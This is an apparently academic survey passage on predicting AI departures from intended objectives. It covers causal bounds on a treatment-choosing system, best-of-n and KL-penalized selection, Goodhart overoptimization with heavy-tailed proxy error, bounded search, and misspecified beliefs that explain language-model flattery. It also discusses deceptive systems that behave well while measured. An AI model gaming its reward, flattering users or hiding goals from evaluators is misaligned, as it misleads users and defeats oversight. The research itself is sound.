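Their main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and aims for as many good outcomes as possible. Blood pressure, coded as 0 or 1, also affects the outcome. Patients fall into five equally common types, which are hidden from everyone. The system must now treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1.

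The table shows whether each type has a good outcome (1) or a bad one (0), first under treatment 0 and then under treatment 1. Models A and B are two world models the system might have.

| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Outcomes in training | With the second drug, model A | With the second drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
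| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Both models reproduce the training data exactly, so a system with either one would choose treatment 1 in training. With the second drug, model A predicts a good outcome for 80% of patients under treatment 1 and 20% under treatment 0, so a system with this model keeps prescribing treatment 1. Model B predicts a good outcome for 40% under treatment 1 and 80% under treatment 0, so a system with this model switches to treatment 0.

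The models give the same results for types 1 and 4, because the second drug changes nothing for patients whose blood pressure was already 1. They can differ on the other 60%. For treatment 1, the worst case is that none of those patients recovers, which leaves 0.4 from types 1 and 4. For treatment 0, the best case is that all of them recover, which gives 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Treatment 1's expected advantage could therefore be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. The same calculation for treatment 0's advantage gives 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. Both numbers are below zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The data are still informative, because without them each advantage could be as low as −1.

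The forecast improves if the new situation was common in training. Suppose the success rates among patients with a blood pressure of 1 are still 100% for treatment 1 and 50% for treatment 0, but 90% of the training patients had that blood pressure. The worst case for treatment 1 is then 0.9, and the best case for treatment 0 is 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55. Treatment 1 is better by at least 0.35 in every valid world model, so the system will choose it. With these success rates, the observer can make that prediction whenever more than two-thirds of the training patients have a blood pressure of 1.

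### Loosening the assumptions

Bellot and colleagues then relax their assumptions and recalculate the bounds for the original clinic.

| What the observer assumes | Lowest advantage of treatment 1 | Lowest advantage of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact grounding, known objective | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The system's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 in total | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The system pursues a proxy that is satisfied in at least 90% of good outcomes | −0.64 | −0.82 |

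A real system may not respond to small differences between decisions. To allow for this, an observer can require d to beat d\* by more than some margin λ instead of by more than zero. The forecast then applies to a system that only roughly maximises its utility, but the observer can make a forecast in fewer cases. In the clinic where 90% of patients had a blood pressure of 1, the guaranteed advantage of 0.35 would exceed a margin of 0.3 but not one of 0.4.

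The result for proxies is the most relevant to goal misgeneralization. Suppose that the system pursues its own notion of health, Y\*, and that whenever the outcome is really good, Y\* is satisfied with a probability of at least α. Treatment 1's advantage on Y\* is then at least

α P₁(z, Y = 1) − 1,

where P₁ is the probability in training under treatment 1. With α = 0.9 this gives 0.36 − 1 = −0.64. With α = 0 it gives −1, which is no information at all. The observer doesn't have to know how the proxy relates to health in the new environment, because the bound already allows for the worst.

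However, this formula can never exceed zero, so it can't rule out a treatment by itself. The observer also needs a limit on how often the system counts a bad outcome as a good one. If that happens at most 10% of the time and α is 0.9, treatment 1's advantage in the clinic with 90% would still be at least 0.81 − 0.595, or about 0.2. The observer can therefore forecast the choices of a system with the wrong objective, but only by assuming that the proxy closely matched the real outcome in training.

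Knowing the causal structure narrows the range. In the original clinic, some hidden trait might affect both blood pressure and recovery, so patients with naturally high values may be a poor guide to patients whose values a drug has raised. Suppose a measured variable, such as age group, accounts for all such traits. Then, within each age group, the patients who already had a blood pressure of 1 show how the others would respond. Bellot and colleagues prove that this gives tighter bounds. If the second drug can't change the measured variable, as is true of age, a standard adjustment gives the exact answer. These results apply only if the system's own world model has the same causal structure, because its choices depend on that model.

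The framework also excludes causal loops, so it may fail where feedback matters. It assumes unlimited data, including data on decisions that a trained system may almost never take. The bounds treat every valid world model alike, however contrived. A system whose training favours simple models might be much easier to predict than the bounds suggest, though an observer would need evidence that its training does favour them.

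### Observations that narrow the range

If a system knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, the observer cannot rule out any decision, however much training data there is. The lowest possible advantage is then −1 for both treatments. Bellot and colleagues show how information about the new patients helps, using a move to an older population in which 90% have a blood pressure of 1, compared with 40% in training. If the system learns this figure, the lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 among those patients rises to about −0.55, though treatment 0's stays at −1.

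Experiments help more, even when they reproduce only part of the change. Suppose the new environment fixes both diet and blood pressure, and only 10% of training patients had that combination, leaving the other 90% unknown. If the system has also trained on a trial that fixed everyone's diet, and 60% of the patients in it had the right blood pressure, the unknown share falls to 40%. Bellot and colleagues prove that such additional environments tighten the bounds. The system must have learned from the trial, because a trial that an observer runs privately gives no further information about what the system believes, only about the patients.

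The observer can also watch the system choose in the new environment, or in a safe simulation of it. In the clinic, one prescription for a patient on the second drug would show whether the system's world model favours treatment 0 or treatment 1, as long as its objective is the one the observer assumed. If the objective is also in doubt, a surprising prescription could come from either the objective or the world model. The observer then needs a case where the competing explanations predict different choices, or must change the system's beliefs directly and see how its choices change, as later experiments on language models do.

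## How the strength of selection predicts the size of a departure

Knowing exactly what score a training process uses isn't enough to predict how far the trained system will go to raise it. Light training on readers' ratings might make a language model's answers clearer, while heavier training on the same ratings might make them flattering. We can model this without looking inside the system by treating training as selection: we draw a number of outputs from the model before training and keep the one that the specified objective scores highest. The number of draws, called the search budget, helps predict how large the departure will be.

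### Keeping the best of n

Engineers also use this procedure directly and call it best-of-n. The options are n outputs from the starting model, and the criterion is the score. The procedure requires no beliefs about consequences because the score applies to finished outputs.

Selection makes high-scoring outputs likelier than they were in the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the size of this change. For each output, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average over the outputs that selection produces. The result is zero if nothing has changed. Measured in nats, it is a close relative of counting optimization in bits. For best-of-n, the usual formula is

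KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Each output has a rank u, the share of the starting model's outputs that score lower. For a single draw, u is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. For the highest of n draws, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence from the starting model is the average of log n + (n − 1) log u over that draw. Log u averages −1/n for the highest draw, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.40 nats for n = 10, 3.62 for n = 100 and 5.91 for n = 1,000.

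The formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers had treated it as exact. Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability and the score favours "yes". However many answers we draw, selection can at most make "yes" certain, which is a distance of log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.62 nats for 100 draws and keeps growing with more draws. The formula is nearly exact when the same output rarely comes up twice. If no output has a probability above one in a million, its error is at most 0.02 nats at n = 100. Paragraph-long answers may well meet that condition, unlike one-word answers.

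### The optimum of training with a drift penalty

A trained model usually writes one answer and compares it with nothing, so best-of-n may look like the wrong description. The connection comes from a common way of training language models. Developers first train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to raise the reward, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The trained policy π should maximise

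average reward under π − β KL(π, π₀),

where π₀ is the starting model and β is the price of each nat of drift. The best possible policy is

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here r(y) is the reward for output y, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to be maximised equals β log Z − β KL(π, π\*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence in the second reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the only optimal policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) shows that the same proof covers an agent's whole sequence of states and actions.

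Suppose 1% of a starting model's answers are flattering, and flattery earns 2 more units of reward than plain answers. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(2/β). Best-of-n picks a flattering answer whenever at least one of the n draws is flattering, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Penalty β | Flattering answers after training | Draws that give the same share |
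|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 44 |
| 0.25 | 97% | about 340 |

A policy trained with β = 0.5 writes only one answer, but that answer is flattering as often as the highest-scoring of 44 answers from the old model. Selection from 44 draws is therefore an effective search for this policy. The match can be made exact when there are only two kinds of answer, but it is approximate when there are more, because best-of-n depends only on how the score ranks the outputs, while the reweighting from training also depends on the gaps between their scores.

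### When the score contains random error

Suppose that each output's score is its true value plus an independent error, and that both follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) reports that the highest and lowest of 100 standard normal draws are 5.015 apart on average. By symmetry, the highest averages half of that, or 2.51. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest of 100 scores averages about 3.5. Value and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that score on average, and the chosen output's true value averages about 1.8.

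| Draws | Distance in nats (upper bound) | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

Selecting with a perfect score would have given an output with a true value of 2.5 from 100 draws. The error in the score reduces that value by 0.7 and makes the selected output look 1.8 better than it is. The loss and the overestimate both grow with n, but so does the selected output's true value.

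Reweighting gives a similar result. Raising the average of a normally distributed score by s standard deviations moves the distribution s²/2 nats from the original, so the gain grows with the square root of the distance. At 3.62 nats, the largest possible gain is 2.7 standard deviations, only slightly more than the 2.5 that best-of-100 achieves.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Its mildest form occurs when the score differs from the true value only by random error. For independent normal errors, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the share of the score gain that is real as the variance of the true value divided by the total variance. Since that share is fixed, harder selection always helps. If the true value falls as selection increases, something other than independent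 normal error must be responsible.

### Heavy-tailed error

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an error exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, so enormous errors occasionally occur. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that heavy-tailed error can remove the whole benefit of selection. Suppose only outputs that score above some threshold are kept. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of those outputs returns to the starting model's average as the threshold rises.

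In an invented example, the true value is again standard normal, and the error exceeds any given x above 1 with probability 1/x².

| Outputs kept | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 10 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Top 1 in 100 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 2.8 | 0.02 |

When the errors in the score are heavy-tailed, almost every extreme score comes from one huge error, and an output with a huge error is no better than average. Mild selection still improves the outputs, but harder selection eliminates that gain.

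A drift penalty doesn't reliably prevent this. In the same example, a policy could copy the starting model except once in 10,000 outputs, when it produces an output whose error exceeds a million. The starting model produces such an output once in a trillion. The change raises the average score by about 200 and moves the policy only 0.002 nats from the starting model, but leaves the average true value essentially unchanged. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed score there are policies with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small distance from the starting model, but they don't prove that training would find them.

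They also show that selection can increase the true value without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of that value. Without independence, this can fail. If the score is exact for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for mediocre ones, the highest scores come mostly from mediocre outputs that were overrated by chance. Under strong selection, the average true value then falls to zero again, even though the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality.

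Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models to see which case applies in practice. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests light-tailed errors. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The highest-scoring one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Two models are a small sample, and no search could cover every possible text. The researchers also think that errors in real reward models depend on true quality, so the reassuring theorem doesn't directly apply.

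*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimization becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it becomes harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the tail of the error's distribution determines which form occurs. The heavy-tailed example shows the weak form, because the true value falls back to where it started but no lower.

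### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of how quality changes with selection. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of comparisons they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers that the gold model had labelled. They then selected for answers that scored highly on these proxies, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

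The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL distance. The gold score followed

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d),

where the fitted numbers a and b depend on the proxy and the method. Setting the slope to zero gives the turning points, which are d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at d = 2. That is 4 nats, or about 150 draws. The whole gain disappears at d = 4, which is 16 nats and would take some 24 million draws.

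The researchers chose these formulas because they fitted the data well, not because a theory required them. Still, they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. This is good evidence that the size of a departure can be predicted from the strength of selection, at least for one kind of model and a known gold standard.

Since independent normal error can't make quality fall, Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, in which selection pushes outputs beyond the range where the proxy learned its patterns. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the reward model's training data, the reward model learns to reward length, and strong selection then produces answers that are far too long. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they allowed more selection before quality fell. By contrast, quality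 peaked at almost the same distance for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

Distances aren't directly comparable between the two methods. Reinforcement learning moved much farther than best-of-n for the same improvement, partly because a policy can change in ways that don't affect the score. The drift penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given distance and worked much like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

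### Later tests of the curve

The rise and fall has since appeared in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted their results too, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape is still uncertain. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern when the reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader checks. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

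An error in the proxy does not always cause the fall, because its effect depends on which outputs it favours. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. Every score it gives is wrong, but it still ranks all outputs correctly, so selecting by it does no harm.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add something that Gao and colleagues had measured but couldn't describe neatly, which is the effect of the amount of preference data. They model the problem as choosing among normally distributed values using M pairwise comparisons, and prove that

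gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true values, K is the distance in nats, and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, increasing it further can't raise the maximum gain. With 300,000 comparisons and an assumed p of 0.01, that happens at about 8.7 nats. Ten times as much data would raise the maximum gain by only 12%.

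The experiments on the predicted effect of data used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). The peak gain grew roughly with √(log M), much more slowly than √M, though log M fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy. The experiments selected or reweighted existing samples instead of training new policies. The theory also gives a ceiling on the gain, so it can predict when further selection is pointless but not how far quality will fall.

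A proxy's accuracy on a fixed test can fail to predict the turning point. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of stories, then used these judges to train other models to write. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on the fixed test than judges that answered directly. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the less accurate judges produced writing models with a higher peak rating from a separate evaluator. The two kinds of judge also had different training, so reasoning may not be the cause. The evaluator was itself a language model that agreed with readers' votes on only 79% of held-out pairs, and a limited follow-up with another evaluator was inconclusive.

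### What selection strength leaves out

The selection model predicts how large a departure will be, but not what form it will take. In the example with normal errors, 1.8 points of undeserved score could come from length, flattery or a confident tone. An observer who has both the starting model and the score can partly find out which by drawing 1,000 outputs and reading the ones that score highest. That won't help when two behaviours score equally. For example, the agent that ranks plans by keys and the agent that ranks them by chests earn the same reward in training. If we treat whole policies as the options, reweighting multiplies the probabilities of both by the same factor, so the choice between them depends entirely on how likely each was at the start.

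The model also works only if the starting model can produce the option, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. An output with a probability of one in a trillion would need a reward advantage of nearly 28β to become as likely as all the others together, and 1,000 draws would almost certainly miss it. In practice, reinforcement learning starts each update from the previous policy, so it can build up in stages a behaviour that sampling the original model would never reveal. Gao and colleagues add that their curves may break down for systems that deliberately manipulate the proxy, a caveat relevant to language models that reason about their grader.

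Training may also stop well short of the optimum. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) criticise the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that training produces a model that satisfies its specified objective. They give three reasons why it fails: the network may be unable to represent the best policy, the training data are a finite sample of the situations that matter, and the training algorithm stops before it finds the best available weights. This is a sound objection to treating π\* as a description of a real system. The formula gives the target of training, so a forecast based on it needs checking against the policy that training produced.

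Maier and colleagues argue that the strong form of Goodhart's law is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI, and that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimization. Calling the strong form a plausible default needs more evidence than they give. They show that some error always exists, but an error need not have a heavy tail or favour harmful outputs, and the constant offset does neither. They also argue that errors have many ways to grow because a proxy leaves out many aspects of human preferences. This is a reason for concern, but it doesn't establish how heavy the tail is.

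Their claim about the turning point is strongest where nobody can measure the intended objective. Where a trusted measure exists, Gao and colleagues' test at n = 60,000 shows that researchers can sometimes forecast beyond the observed range. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) also tries to forecast the gain, using human ratings before optimization begins, but only for small distances from the starting model.

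The case for a limit holds even if the strong form isn't the default. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, pursuing a fixed and misspecified objective with enough capability leads to catastrophe, while limiting capability by the right amount gives valuable results. Maier and colleagues propose stopping training early as one limit. This deliberately increases one of their three errors, the failure to find the best available weights, so a model that falls short of its specified objective may serve the intended one better.

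## When the search itself is flawed

An agent can have the objective its designers intended and still act as if it had a different one. Its search may stop before it reaches the best option or skip that option, or false beliefs may make the best option look bad. Changing the agent's objective would fix none of these faults, so an observer needs to distinguish them from a wrong objective.

### Short sight, impatience and false beliefs

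Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with a reward of 1 one step to its left and a reward of 10 three steps to its right. The episode ends when it reaches either. The agent ranks plans by reward, as its designers intended, but it looks only two steps ahead. None of the plans it considers reaches the 10, so it takes the 1 in every episode. Someone who watched a hundred episodes might conclude that it prefers small rewards.

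Moving the 10 one step closer tests that conclusion. The short-sighted agent now finds the 10 and takes it, while an agent that prefers the small reward still goes left.

An agent that switches to the 10 could be impatient rather than short-sighted. If each step of delay cuts a reward to a fifth of its value, the 1 is worth 0.2 at the start and the 10 only 0.08, but the 10 is worth 0.4 once it is two steps away. Or the agent could falsely believe that a wall blocks the corridor just beyond the second square to its right, and that it can therefore reach the 10 only in the new position. The table shows what each agent takes after four separate changes to the original corridor. All but the first agent already search the whole corridor.

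| Agent | 10 moved one step closer | Agent starts one step closer to the 10 | 10 raised to 100 | Search lengthened to three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks two steps ahead | Large | Large | Small | Large |
| Prefers the small reward | Small | Small | Small | Small |
| Impatient | Large | Large | Large | Small |
| Believes in the wall | Large | Small | Small | Small |

The first three changes are enough to tell all four agents apart by their behaviour. If the observer can also lengthen the search, the last column shows directly whether the budget was the problem.

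A search can also miss good options, however far ahead it looks, because of how it discards plans. Suppose the first step to the right loses 1 point, and the agent drops every plan that begins with a loss. It will never collect the 10 points, although the whole plan is worth 9. If the loss moves to the second step, this agent goes right. An agent whose objective weighted the loss far more heavily than the reward would not go right in either case.

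### Inferring the budget along with the goal

An observer who assumes that an agent plans perfectly will mistake its search errors for preferences. The observer can instead infer the agent's search budget together with its goal.

Suppose the agent in the corridor prefers either the large or the small reward and looks either two or three steps ahead. The observer starts by giving the four combinations equal probability and assumes the agent follows its search 90% of the time. The agent takes the small reward in the original corridor, then takes the large one when it is placed closer.

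| Goal and budget | Probability of first choice | Probability of second choice | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, two steps | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Large, three steps | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Small, two steps | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Small, three steps | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

The observer now gives a probability of 0.83 to the large reward being the goal, and the same probability to the two-step budget. An observer who had assumed a three-step search would compare only the second and fourth rows. Their products are equal, so that observer would have learned nothing about the goal from the two choices.

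Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues developed this approach in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020). They model an agent that searches with a limited budget, carries out the partial plan it finds, and then plans again. Their algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, keeps many guesses, each combining a goal with a partial plan. When the agent acts, the algorithm gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the action, and it extends a guessed plan only when the plan runs out. The test domains included a grid of doors, keys and gems and a puzzle of stacking lettered blocks into words. The method inferred goals more accurately than standard inverse reinforcement learning, even from agents that failed or had to backtrack.

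Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023), use a hidden variable, the budget, for how long an agent runs a step-by-step algorithm before it acts. They infer the budget and the agent's goal together from its choices. Because the algorithm produces an answer at every step, a single run gives the predictions for every budget up to its length. They applied the model to routes through mazes, people's choice of words when describing something to a partner, and human chess moves. It predicted behaviour at least as well as models that treat errors as Boltzmann noise, and the inferred budgets were related to the players' skill.

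Distinguishing flawed search from Boltzmann noise helps predict departures from the objective. An agent with Boltzmann noise makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so raising the 10 to 100 should improve its choices, but the change has no effect on an agent whose search always stops before reaching it.

Inferring the budget doesn't remove the general ambiguity between planners and rewards, because the observer still has to choose which kinds of search to consider. In the example, no combination included impatience or a false wall, so the errors could only be attributed to the budget. The same problem can arise with a trained network, because its errors may not look like those of any simple algorithm stopped early.

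### Good planning with the wrong world model

More experience would normally correct a false belief such as the one about the wall. But if an agent cannot represent the truth, even unlimited data can leave it with a bad policy. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, use this idea to explain why language models flatter users, invent facts and deceive. They borrow the mathematics from the economists Esponda and Pouzo.

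The agent chooses an action *a* from a set A and observes a consequence *y*, such as a user's approval. The true probabilities of the consequences are Q(y | a), which the agent doesn't know. It has a class of world models, each with its own probabilities Q_θ(y | a), and this class is misspecified if it doesn't contain Q or anything arbitrarily close to it. If the agent takes each action *a* with frequency π(a), the models that fit its experience best are

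Θ\*(π) = the values of θ that minimise Σ_a π(a) KL(Q(· | a), Q_θ(· | a)).

The agent then picks the action with the highest expected utility according to its best-fitting models. Its actions determine what data it gets, the data determine its beliefs, and its beliefs determine its next actions.

An action is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if always taking it produces beliefs under which it is the best choice. More generally, a set of actions is self-justifying if beliefs formed by taking some mixture of actions from the set can justify every action in it. Any action in such a set is rationalizable. To find all rationalizable actions, one starts with every possible action, removes those that no learnable belief could justify, and repeats with those that remain.

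A hypothetical assistant shows how an agent can get stuck. Its objective is approval, and when a user is mistaken, it can either agree or correct the mistake. It has only two models of users.

| | Approval when it agrees | Approval when it corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1: users want agreement | 60% | 40% |
| Model 2: users want accuracy | 30% | 80% |
| Real users | 60% | 80% |

If the assistant always agrees, it sees 60% approval. Model 1 fits that exactly, and agreeing is best according to model 1, so agreeing is an equilibrium. Always correcting is also an equilibrium, because it produces 80% approval and supports model 2. The assistant's starting point determines which equilibrium it reaches.

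Occasionally trying the other action doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the assistant corrects users in 10% of its answers. Model 1 is wrong about those answers, which gives it an average loss of 0.03 nats, but model 2 is wrong about the other 90%, which gives it an average loss of 0.17. The assistant therefore keeps model 1, even though corrections earn more approval in its own records. It would have to correct users more than about 36% of the time before model 2 fitted better. Even if users approved of 95% of corrections, model 1 would still fit better at the 10% rate. Adding a third model with the true figures would solve the problem at once, with no change to the objective or the reward.

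The main theorem that Xu and colleagues take from Esponda and Pouzo covers agents that keep learning. Suppose the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, its beliefs come to concentrate on the best-fitting models, and its actions become optimal given those beliefs. Then, with probability one, every action it settles on or keeps returning to is rationalizable. Xu and colleagues infer that a system is guaranteed to be safe only if all its rationalizable actions are safe. The invented assistant is not guaranteed to be safe, since both of its actions are rationalizable.

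They conclude that developers should shape what a model can believe instead of only adjusting its rewards. They report that experiments on six families of language models reproduced the predicted patterns, including regions where safe behaviour abruptly gives way to stable bad behaviour. They say this rules out explanations in which the agent has a correct world model.

That conclusion is too strong. A model that flatters people because it values agreement for its own sake could make the same choices as one that wrongly believes people want agreement. Training on biased ratings can also select for flattery without the model having any beliefs about users. It is unclear how closely a language model resembles the theorem's Bayesian learner. A better test would be to change what a model believes about its users while keeping the reward fixed, and to predict beforehand when the flattery should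 stop.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

A short search or a false belief tends to produce the same mistake every time, while other mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of language models' error is of each kind. They wanted to know whether more capable systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting without any consistent goal (the "hot mess" of the title).

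They gave a model the same question many times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how widely individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 when the model makes the same error every time and approaches 1 when nearly all the error comes from variance.

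The arithmetic is easiest with the Brier score, one of the study's three measures of error. In a question with four options, where A is correct, each answer is a list of four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, so the correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). The error is the sum of the squared differences from the correct answer, which is 0 for A and 2 for any other option. The figures below are invented.

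| Answers over many attempts | Average error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Each option 25% of the time | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A 70%, the others 10% each | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.8 |
| A 95%, B 5% | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.95 |

In the third row, the average answer is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), so bias² is 0.3² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.12. The rest of the 0.6 is variance. The last row has the highest error-incoherence, even though all its mistakes are the same. For a model that alternates between the right answer and one particular wrong answer, the measure equals the model's accuracy on that question. A high value therefore doesn't mean that the errors differ.

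Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in mid-2025. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, questions about the models' own attitudes to topics such as being switched off, and real software problems. For the software problems, the researchers recorded which automated tests each attempt passed. They usually collected at least 30 attempts per question.

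Their most consistent finding was that error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of its actions. Models reason longer about hard questions, so difficulty might explain this. To check, the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

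When the researchers raised the reasoning budget through the models' settings, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model but Sonnet 4. A larger search budget therefore doesn't necessarily make behaviour more erratic, and an unusually long attempt may instead be a sign that the model's search has gone wrong.

Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with model size, but this trend was noisy.

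The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a program that steps repeatedly towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Each network learned to predict the next step, then followed a whole path using its own predictions. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

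Averaging several answers is one way to tell bias from variance. With o4-mini on the science questions, averaging groups of up to 32 answers cut the variance roughly in proportion to group size and left the bias unchanged. Averaging wouldn't help the agent in the corridor, because it takes the small reward every time. Averaging is also impractical for many real tasks, because an agent often can't undo an action and try again.

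### The dispute over incoherence

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of goals nobody trained for. The study drew strong criticism when it appeared, much of it about the word "incoherence". Critics pointed out that the study measures the share of error due to variance, whereas people ordinarily call an agent incoherent when its actions undermine each other or serve no steady purpose. By the study's measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent, while a skilled poker player who bluffs at random, as good strategy requires, could look incoherent.

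One critic imagined a very capable system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error is variance, but it could still have a harmful goal. One of the researchers replied that such a system would still be preferable, because any unintended goal it pursued would probably differ between copies and over time. He accepted the point about the broken model.

Another researcher on the team agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. The team also accepted that some wording had overstated what the results mean for AI safety. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" throughout, and the team rewrote parts of the accompanying blog post to clarify that the measure does not cover how often a model fails or how consistent its successes are.

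The researchers conceded some points, but not the criticism that in most of the experiments on model size, larger models were no less coherent than smaller ones. They replied that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that they claim only that greater size doesn't reliably make errors more consistent. The blog post now describes the relationship between size and coherence as inconsistent, which fits the data better than either side's stronger statements.

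Critics also said that the study leaves out deceptive systems, which behave well while pursuing a hidden goal. The reply was that such a system would consistently bring about the wrong outcome, so its failures would count as bias. That is true only if the system acts on its hidden goal consistently while someone is measuring. If it acted on the goal in 5% of attempts at a task, always in the same way, it would match the last row of the table and score 0.95. If it behaved perfectly throughout the test, there would be no error to divide into bias and variance.

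The most important objection for search explanations is critics' argument that the small networks in the optimizer experiment had high bias because they lacked ability, which is no evidence that they had a different aim. The corridor shows the same problem. The short-sighted agent and the agent that prefers small rewards make the same choice every time, so all their error is bias, yet only the second has the wrong objective. The split between bias and variance can suggest whether an error is systematic enough for a search model to explain, but someone still has to vary the budget, the beliefs and the layout to find the cause.

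The study also provides little evidence about badly specified objectives. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks had no important flaws in their objectives, since each had a well-defined target. They warn that if the training objective is wrong, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve and their other errors shrink.

### When something exploits an imperfect search

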